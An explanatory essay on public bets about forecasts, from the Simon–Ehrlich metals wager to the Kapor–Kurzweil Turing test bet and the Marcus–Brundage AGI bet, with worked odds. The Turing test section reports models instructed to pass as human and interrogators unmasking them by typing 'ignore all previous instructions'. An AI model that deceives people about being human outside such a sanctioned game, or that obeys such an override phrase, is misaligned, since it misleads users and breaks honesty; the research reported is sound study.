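# Public bets on AI capabilities and timelines, from the Simon–Ehrlich wager to the Marcus–Brundage bet

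## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and what a bet on a forecast needs

In a public bet on a forecast, people who disagree about the future put money on something that anyone will be able to observe by a certain date, and they publish the terms. Researchers, entrepreneurs and writers have made such bets about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2002. Some depend on a single test, while others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person across many kinds of task. The most famous bet of this sort dates from 1980, when the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on the price of five metals. People were still arguing about the result when Ehrlich died in March 2026.

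### A quarrel about scarcity

Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford, had become famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), a bestseller in which he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He thought a growing population would use up the planet's resources and make raw materials much more expensive. Simon, at the University of Maryland, thought more people meant more minds to solve problems. He accepted that shortages would push prices up for a while. But Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy explain in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* that he expected people to respond by consuming less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. He thought the price would end up lower than before the shortage.

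Nobody can observe scarcity directly, but the two theories implied opposite changes in prices. Price could therefore serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity or task that stands in for what the parties disagree about. Simon made his offer in *Social Science Quarterly*, after Ehrlich had written that he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials whose prices governments did not control, and any date more than a year away.

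Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. According to the biographical article *Julian Simon* (2018), he called it an "astonishing offer" and said he was accepting "before other greedy people jump in". His supporters have since said that he accepted with great reluctance, which his remarks don't suggest, and that he never thought these metal prices a critical indicator. Metals were indeed an odd choice for a man whose main warnings concerned food, as Hannah Ritchie points out in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

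### The contract and the check

The two sides signed on October 6, 1980. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten at September 1980 prices, for a total of $1,000. Ten years later they would price the same quantities again and correct for inflation with the US Consumer Price Index. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's real price had risen, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the price had fallen. A war clause would cancel the bet if the United States was at war in late September 1990. Simon had first proposed $10,000 but cut the sum to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered, not the amount. Ehrlich's side complained about the cut, which eventually saved them more than $5,000.

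In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. It is tempting to read this as a fall of 57.6 percent in the price of a $1,000 basket, but Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars, and consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent over the decade. The sum goes like this:

- To keep pace with inflation, the $1,000 basket would have had to cost about $1,580 in 1990.
- The check covered the shortfall, so the metals must actually have cost about $1,580 − $576 = $1,004.
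- The fall in real value was therefore $576 ÷ $1,580, or about 36 percent.

Pooley and Tupy also give 36 percent. Before adjusting for inflation, the basket's price had hardly changed, while most other things had become more expensive. By Ritchie's figures, which use yearly average prices, tin and tungsten fell more than 60 percent in real terms and copper around 20 percent, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been up.

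### How much one decade can show

After losing, Ehrlich said, "The bet doesn't mean anything," as the environmental scientist Donella Meadows quoted him in a 1991 column. He compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and reports, on passing the tenth floor, that all is going well so far. Later work on metal prices gives Ehrlich's complaint some support, although he had an obvious motive to dismiss a bet he had lost.

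Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, asked how the same bet would have gone in other years. They used inflation-adjusted US Geological Survey prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008 and calculated the result of a ten-year bet starting each year, with equal dollar amounts of each metal. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5 percent of 84 bets, with an average gain of 15 percent. The decade that the two men actually bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich's side, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best for it.

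The 99 bets overlap, though. Bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years of price history, so the record contains only about ten independent decades. An earlier count by decade, which Kiel and colleagues cite, gave Simon five wins out of ten.

The result also depends on how prices are measured. Pooley and Tupy measured them by how many hours a blue-collar worker must work to buy the basket. On that measure, Simon would have won 54.2 percent of the ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019. Switching to hours of work helps him because wages have risen much faster than metal prices since 1900. The contract specified the Consumer Price Index, though hours of work may well be the better measure of abundance.

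The historian Paul Sabin (2013) observes in *Betting the Future of the Planet* that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and that Simon might have lost had the bet started at another time. The choice of metals seems to have mattered less. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner finds that Simon would also have won with a basket of 42 commodities, both in the 1980s and in the decade after. But Emmett and Grabowski (2022), using only what each man could have known in 1980, conclude in *Better lucky than good* that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his basket carefully.

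This limits what an onlooker should learn from Simon's win, which commentators have cited for decades as proof that he was right. Suppose, for illustration, that metal prices have a 60 percent chance of falling over ten years if Simon is right about the long run, and a 40 percent chance if Ehrlich is right. Someone who began undecided, at 50 percent, should then be only 60 percent confident in Simon after seeing the 1990 result.

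Ritchie sides with Simon because of more than a century of price data, not the outcome of the bet. Both men had made claims about the long run, and over that period the real prices of these metals have risen and fallen without much of a trend, even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. These data are far better evidence than any ten-year bet could supply, but they took a century to collect, and bettors want a result within their lifetimes.

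### The bet that Simon refused

Simon wanted a rematch. In 1995 the *San Francisco Chronicle* quoted him as saying that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved, in the United States and the world. *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* (Collins, 2011) recounts that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider responded with a list of 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004, and offered to bet $1,000 on each. The list included global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, cropland and firewood per person, the number of living species, deaths from AIDS, and the gap in wealth between the richest and the poorest tenth of humanity.

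Simon declined all 15. He compared his forecast to predicting better performances at the next Olympics, and his opponents' proposals to bets on the condition of the track, the weather or the officials. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, death rates and food supply. He also objected that government policy drove some of the trends, and that pollution tends to worsen as a country industrializes and then ease as it gets rich.

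The Ehrlichs thought Simon was blustering. In their account, available in Econlib's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*, they hoped to make him retract his claim, to win money for environmental charities, or to show the public that he would not back his words. James Salzman, a law professor and friend of Ehrlich's, gives a more serious argument for their list in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026): a stable climate, clean air and living species are public goods that nobody buys or sells, so a shortage of them never shows up in a price. Ehrlich admitted to Salzman that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to see how strongly markets push commodity prices down. Meadows had judged in 1991 that the bet changed no minds, but it seems to have eventually changed Ehrlich's on this point.

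Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak scored the 15 items in 2021, the economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Truth Serum*. They found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won all the items except skin cancer.

So each side proposed the measures it expected to win on, and each was mostly right about them. The two camps may hardly have disagreed about the forecasts. A cornucopian can agree, for example, that people will burn less firewood as they get richer. They disputed which numbers matter, and a bet cannot settle that. Caplan argues that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept, and that a bet is informative because both sides agreed beforehand that the measure counts. This is a fair defense of Simon's refusal, but a weaker defense of what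 he had told the newspaper, because by saying "every measure" he had invited his opponents to pick the measures.

### What the parties have to write down

The 1980 contract worked as a contract, whatever one thinks of its lesson. Both sides knew what they had promised, and the loser paid without a dispute. To get there, the parties had to operationalize their quarrel, that is, replace a vague claim with conditions that people can observe and judge. The written conditions that decide who has won are the bet's resolution criteria. A usable bet has these parts:

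| Part | What it settles | In the 1980 wager |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the parties really disagree about | Whether population growth makes resources scarcer |
| Proxy | What they will look at instead | The real price of five metals |
| Deadline | When they will look | September 1990 |
| Judge | Who applies the criteria | Nobody; published prices and an inflation index were enough |
| Stakes | What each side can lose | The change in the real value of a $1,000 basket |
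| Odds | How one side's stake compares with the other's | Not fixed in advance |

The Simon–Ehrlich wager needed no judge because metal prices are published every day. No comparable figure shows whether a machine has achieved AGI, held a good conversation or written a good novel, so a bet about AI often needs a person to decide.

The last two rows need some arithmetic. Most bets on AI pay a fixed sum to whoever wins. In such a bet, the break-even probability is the chance of winning at which the expected gain is zero:

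break-even probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + opponent's stake)

Someone who stakes $100 against an opponent's $300 breaks even on average if their chance of winning is 25 percent, which is their share of the $400 total. The expected gain (0.25 × $300) and the expected loss (0.75 × $100) are then both $75. They should like the bet if they think the chance is higher, and the opponent should like it if they think the chance is lower. With equal stakes, the break-even probability is 50 percent. Two people who put the chance of an event at 90 and 60 percent disagree a good deal, but they have no reason to bet at equal stakes because both would want to bet that it happens. They could bet if the first person staked $300 on the event against the second person's $100, since the break-even probability would then be 75 percent, which is between their estimates.

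The formula does not fit the 1980 wager, because the payment grew with the price change. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 money, since a price cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. In such a contract, the size of the likely rises and falls matters as well as their frequency, which is why Kiel and colleagues report an average return alongside the share of wins.

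A later bet shows how much the form of the payoff can matter. In 2005 the journalist John Tierney and Rita Simon, Julian's widow, bet $5,000 against the banker Matthew Simmons, who expected oil to average more than $200 a barrel in 2010. The bet was modeled on the 1980 wager, and Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* describes it as Tierney's homage to Simon. Oil averaged about $80, and Simmons's side lost the full stake. Yet Sabin puts the inflation-adjusted price of oil in 2010 slightly above its 2005 level. Under the 1980 formula, with $5,000 of oil in place of the metals, Simmons would have collected a few hundred dollars. The result of a win-or-lose bet shows onlookers only which side of the threshold the outcome fell on, not how far from it.

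### A register for long bets

A bet that runs for decades needs someone to hold the money, remember the terms and be around at the end. Long Bets, a public register that belongs to the nonprofit Long Now Foundation, exists for this. Kevin Kelly writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that he and Stewart Brand founded it in 2002 to make people more responsible about their predictions. A predictor pays $50 to publish a forecast with an argument for it, and a challenger may then take the other side. Both donate the same amount at the start, at least $200 each, and the bet must run for at least two years. The foundation reviews the terms, invests the stakes, rules on the outcome and pays the winner's chosen charity. It keeps half of the investment growth.

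With equal stakes, a bettor needs a 50 percent chance of winning to break even, ignoring what the money could have earned elsewhere. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares a bet with investing the same sum and giving it away later. He assumes that the stakes grow by 3 percent a year on Long Bets and would grow by 7 percent in the stock market. A bettor then needs a chance of winning, *p*, such that 2 × *p* × 1.03^*t* is greater than 1.07^*t*, where *t* is the number of years. That chance is about 54 percent for a two-year bet and 73 percent for a ten-year bet. Beyond roughly 18 years, even a bettor who was certain to win would have more to give away by investing. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the first bet on the Long Bets register, a 27-year bet on whether a machine would pass for human in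 a text conversation.

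## 2002: Kapor and Kurzweil bet on the Turing test

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicted that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. In a Turing test, judges exchange text with people and a machine and try to tell which is the machine. The stakes are $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded, and if Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation.

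The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He left most of the practical details open, including who the judges should be, and Kapor and Kurzweil needed months to settle those details.

### Two views of what a machine would need

The computing power that a fixed sum buys had grown exponentially for decades, and Kurzweil argued that it would eventually match the brain's. For the software, he expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain by working out how its regions process information and copying those methods in code. In a later interview on Science Friday, he said computing had grown 75 quadrillionfold over 81 years, which is a doubling about every 17 months. He thought human ability required roughly a trillion calculations per second, and the last point on his chart was 135 billion. At the same pace, computers would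 reach a trillion in about four years.

This was a minority view when he made the bet. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalls that he first named 2029 in a 1999 book. Soon afterward, he says, AI experts at a Stanford conference expected it to take hundreds of years for a machine to pass, if one ever did. By 2006, the consensus at a Dartmouth conference was 25 to 50 years.

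Kapor argued that people's physical experience shapes how they think and talk, and that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning. He also thought people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know about physical and emotional life. He concluded that a machine that had read every book would still lack this knowledge, and that a judge would notice. In a passage in Long Now's *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he called human knowledge and culture "such a broad canvas" that nobody could foresee when, or even if, a machine would fool a judge.

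### The rules

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the procedure that the two men agreed on:

1. A committee of three people runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third with a middle-ground view. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, the people whom the judges will interview alongside the machine. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
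3. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text, for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial, six of them with the computer.
4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
5. A session consists of at least three trials, and therefore at least 72 hours of interviews.

The computer must meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must label it human. Second, its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils. The median is the middle of the three ranks that a candidate receives. An invented trial shows how this works:

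| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Foil 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Judge A labels the computer a machine and the other two judges label it human. The computer then meets the first condition, and it also meets the second because its median rank of 3 is higher than those of Foils 2 and 3. The ranking is meant to keep a computer from passing just because the judges are lenient. If all three judges labeled every candidate human but ranked the computer last, it would meet the first condition and fail the second.

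### How much three judges can tell

If Judge C had recognized the machine and ranked it last, the computer would have failed on both counts. A panel this small gives noisy results. Suppose the computer fools each judge independently with probability *p*. It fools all three with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so its chance of meeting the first condition is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

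At *p* = 0.3, when most judges would recognize the machine as a machine, its chance of passing a single trial is still about 22 percent. At *p* = 0.5 it is 50 percent.

More trials would help, but Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify in the general rules how the trials in a session combine. The committee would have to decide, and a great deal depends on its choice. Here are the chances of meeting the first condition under three possible policies, for a session of three independent trials:

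| The computer must succeed in | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one trial | 52% | 87.5% |
| At least two trials | 12% | 50% |
| All three trials | 1% | 12.5% |

Repeated sessions also favor Kurzweil, since he wins if a computer passes once before the end of 2029. Kurzweil, any other committee member or the foundation can call a session early, but a committee member who does so has to find the money for it. The foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. With three sessions in total, a machine with a 12 percent chance of passing each one would have a 32 percent chance of passing at least once.

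The two men can also amend the general rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either is unavailable. They may do this only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground is broad enough that a committee in 2029 could use it to argue for harder questioning, or for dropping a requirement that seemed unrelated to intelligence.

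### A premature claim in 2014

On June 8, 2014, the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. It convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

The organizers had set the pass mark at 30 percent. The computer scientist Aaronson points out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”* that Turing had only predicted that machines would fool people 30 percent of the time by about 2000. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) explains that Turing's criterion was that judges should do no better than chance. The judges in this event were right almost 70 percent of the time.

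People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he told them this was premature. He argued that posing as a child with imperfect English in effect restricted the conversation, and that a program can easily fool naive judges in five minutes. When he asked Goostman how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it replied, "Not too many." The Long Now Foundation asked Kapor on Twitter whether the event was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and he answered, "Not at all." Kurzweil's press page preserves the exchange under the title *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

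By the formula above, a machine that fools a third of judges would meet the first condition of the wager in about 26 percent of trials, so the number of judges would have given Kapor little protection against Goostman. The two-hour interviews would have protected him much better, because a program that repeats itself word for word and forgets what it has just heard could hardly pass as human for that long.

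### Tests with language models

Language models have made the five-minute version easy to pass. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants who chatted with one partner for five minutes judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time. They judged real people to be human only 67 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent.

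A judge who chats with one partner at a time has no person to compare it with, so the same researchers ran a three-party test. In this version, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine side by side and then picks the human. The researchers first released the results in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. The researchers had told both models to play an introverted young person who uses slang. When they told GPT-4.5 only to convince the interrogator that it was human, interrogators picked it 36 percent of the time.

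These conversations were short, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen then extended the time to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, but because the model had changed, it is impossible to tell how much the extra time mattered. Llama 3.1 took part in both versions. Among participants from the same online pool, the share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human fell from 65 to 56 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. Interrogators did no better than guessing against either model.

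The figure of 0.73 should not go into the wager's formula, because the two tests differ. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose one of two candidates, so a dull human partner helped the machine. Kapor and Kurzweil's judges label each of four candidates separately, after much longer interviews. They may also have a better idea of what to try. The most accurate interrogators in the 2026 study typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, but few people thought of this. However, people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. Jones and Bergen suggest running tests of an hour or more, and also using experts in AI or psychology as judges.

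A Finnish experiment from May 2026 is closer in length to the wager's test. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 judges question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the judges to beat chance, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

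In the long games, judges asked only about five questions each on average, while also answering another judge's questions. The sample was small too. The model counted as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with few judges. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy extends to nearly two-thirds of games.

Machines have not succeeded in every test. In one with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, people were right in 60 percent of their games against a bot, according to a summary in *Who are you?* (2026). None of these experiments gave a judge two hours with each candidate.

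### What language models did to the two arguments

Kurzweil's date looks far more plausible now than it did to experts in 2002, and cheaper computing was essential to the progress since then. But he was mostly wrong about the method. The ability to hold a conversation emerged from training large networks to predict text, not from copying the brain region by region.

This counts against Kapor's argument that written text would not be enough. People write a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their face. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences or the weather was among the least effective ways to identify a model. In Finland, only two of the 23 assessments that treated colloquial language as a sign of a human author were correct.

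Some of Kapor's argument still holds. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In their own experiment, judges who looked for a personal self, such as memories, tastes and routines, were right somewhat more often than wrong. Judges who relied on evidence of a physical body and surroundings did no better for it, although there were only 14 such assessments. A judge with the right experience and two hours to use it might still find the gaps Kapor had in mind. But Kapor could be right about what people are like and still lose the bet, because a machine can write well about grief without feeling any.

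### Whether imitation is the right measure

To pass the Turing test, a machine has to hide both what it is and how much it knows. In the 2026 study, interrogators tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something that any AI should know. When the Finnish researchers asked the model to write its own instructions for the test, it wrote that the player should not try to seem intelligent or helpful, should forget details now and then, and should avoid balanced, analytical argument. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying". Bergen thinks it increasingly measures humanlikeness, since models can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

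Kurzweil and Kapor dealt with the problem of lying by allowing both the computer and the human foils to lie and invent life stories, so a machine can claim to have had a childhood. As for the wider objection, Kurzweil maintained in 2014 that the Turing test, with the right rules, is still the right way to assess human-level intelligence in a machine.

A pass would be stronger evidence about a machine's intelligence than a failure would. To keep up an invented life through two hours of hostile questioning, a machine has to remember what it has said, reason about what the judge suspects and know how much an ordinary person knows, all of which takes intelligence. But a machine could fail because it was too knowledgeable or too polite, or because its developers had trained it not to pose as a person. Turing accepted in 1950 that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly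 at his game. A win for Kapor would therefore not by itself show that machines lack human-level intelligence. In The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to replace Turing's, which he thinks cannot reliably detect AGI.

### Where the bet stands

There seems to be no public report of an official session. A forecasting question about the bet was still open in late October 2025, so Kurzweil had not won by then. The experiments described above do not count toward the bet because the committee did not run them.

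The most recent available forecasts date from late 2025, before the 15-minute and Finnish results came out. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) covers this exact wager. On October 30, 2025, the forecast from 525 people gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. In November 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of a machine passing the Long Bets version by the end of 2029 at only 52 percent, according to a list of related markets on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Since the stakes are equal, the bet would be close to fair at Manifold's odds.

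On a second Metaculus question, the median forecast in October 2025 was that an AI would first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test on May 10, 2029 (Metaculus, 2022). That is less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline, which suggests that timing could decide the bet. The forecast also fits poorly with an 85 percent chance of his winning, unless forecasters expect his committee to run an easier test.

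## 2022 to 2026: Marcus's challenge to Musk and his bet with Brundage

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, tweeted to Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, the year Kurzweil's bet ends. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the methods behind current AI, offered to bet Musk $100,000 that it would not, but Musk never answered. Two and a half years later Marcus reused much of the offer in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their bet runs to the end of 2027.

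### The offers to Musk

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus explained why he thought seven years was too short. Since 2015, Musk had been promising self-driving cars within about two years. AI systems learned from huge amounts of data, so they did badly in rare situations, where there was little to learn from. Nobody had a good method for combining many mental abilities in one machine.

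"AGI" was too vague to bet on, so Marcus adapted some forecasting questions that he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

1. watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
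4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries;
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and rewrite them in a language that a computer can check step by step, which is called formalization.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks, and Marcus would win otherwise. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes would not show that the intelligence was general.

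The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the $100,000, and other backers soon brought the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) told Musk to take the bet or admit that his forecasts were off-hand hunches. Musk's silence is weak evidence that they were hunches, because $500,000 was a trivial sum for him and losing would have been embarrassing. The terms do not seem to have been unfavorable to him. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) looked at Metaculus forecasts for the five tasks, concluded that Musk would probably win, and suggested that somebody else with a spare $500,000 take his place.

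One reader complained under Marcus's letter that the cooking task tests robotics. If AGI came before dexterous robots, it could fail the task despite its intelligence. This is a good objection to the task but a weaker one to the bet, since Musk needed only three of the five tasks and could have won without cooking if AI had managed three of the other four.

In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The 2022 letter had not included this requirement. It fits the purpose of the bet, and Marcus was free to add it because Musk had not accepted; changing a signed bet would have required both sides to agree. But it makes the bet harder for Musk's side to win, and the forecasters of June 2022 could not have taken it into account.

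By then Musk had made a bolder forecast, guessing in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk did not reply to this either, and his staff did not answer when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

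Marcus wrote a few days later that he would have refused too in Musk's place. Musk had in effect made a claim about all intellectual work, so Marcus could win by naming one thing that the best people can do and AI cannot. Simon had taken the same risk in 1995, when he said that "every measure" of welfare had improved.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades another version of it "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make that version hard to evaluate. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus says he offered another $1 million and again got no reply.

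### The bet with Brundage

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser on preparing for AGI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out the terms of his bet with Marcus. It is a basket bet, which Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists and left out anything physical, so that progress in robot hardware would not decide the outcome.

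| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
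| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | The very best |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | The very best |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | The very best |
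| 10 | Formalize arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature | The very best |

The bettors set the levels themselves, and some are odd. An amendment to task 3 requires the quality of a *New York Times* obituary, which few ordinary adults could match.

Marcus and Brundage must jointly choose a panel of judges to decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and may take months. They are supposed to ask whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guideline. A task should not count as a failure only because nobody attempted it for lack of profit. This protects Brundage if AI could do a task but nobody tried, though the judges may then have to guess what a team could have built.

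The single-system rule is looser in the bet with Brundage than in the offer to Musk. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but developers may adapt a system to a task, much as a person would study screenplays before writing one. The judges can also decide how general a successful system is.

### What the odds imply

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. To break even, Brundage needs a 20,000 ÷ 22,000 chance of winning, or about 91 percent.

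That is a lot to ask of this list. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 demand work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel caliber, and even if AI manages all the other seven, Brundage still needs one of these three. Suppose that AI has a 95 percent chance at each of the seven and a 50 percent chance at each of the three, and that the outcomes are independent. He can then win in three ways:

| Successes among the seven | Chance | Needed from the three | Chance | Both |
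|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69.8% | At least 1 | 87.5% | 61.1% |
| 6 | 25.7% | At least 2 | 50% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% | All 3 | 12.5% | 0.5% |

The total is about 74 percent. Even if the seven were certain, he would win only 87.5 percent of the time, still too low to break even. With the seven at 95 percent, he would need about a 73 percent chance at each of the three to reach that point.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, since a model that could write a great novel could probably write a great screenplay too. If the three hardest tasks always succeeded or failed together, his chance in this example would fall to about 50 percent.

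Readers pointed out at the time that these three tasks go well beyond what anyone expects of a typical person, and one told Marcus he had "probably got a good deal". The bettors agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage would lose with seven, although that result would also be impressive.

Marcus later added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. He is right, because his break-even probability is only 9 percent. Accepting the bet shows that he thought he had at least that much chance of winning, but he could have been 99 percent sure. Readers can infer much more about Brundage's beliefs, because he accepted much less favorable odds.

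Both men promise in the footnotes to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. How much Brundage gave up therefore depends on how much he prefers his own charity to Marcus's. If both men would have donated the money anyway, and Brundage thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him $1,000. The break-even probability is still 91 percent, but the stakes are half as large. If he liked both charities equally, he would have no financial reason to care who won. His reputation would still be at stake, and the two men say the purpose was to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions.

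### Two tasks that AI can probably do

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That estimate now looks too low, most clearly because of task 10, formalization.

"Arbitrary proofs" was a harsh standard because a research paper usually relies on earlier results, and a machine would first have to formalize any that nobody else had. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the task and discussed them with Davis, the bettors softened it. (Litt conceded a bet of his own on AI mathematics in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.) The judges would now pick 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may cite only theorems and definitions that are already in the formal libraries, or that a reader can trace back to them within a limited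 number of extra pages. The bettors have yet to set that limit. The AI must formalize all 20 papers. A system with an independent 95 percent chance of formalizing each paper would pass only 36 percent of the time, and it would need almost 97 percent per paper to have an even chance of passing.

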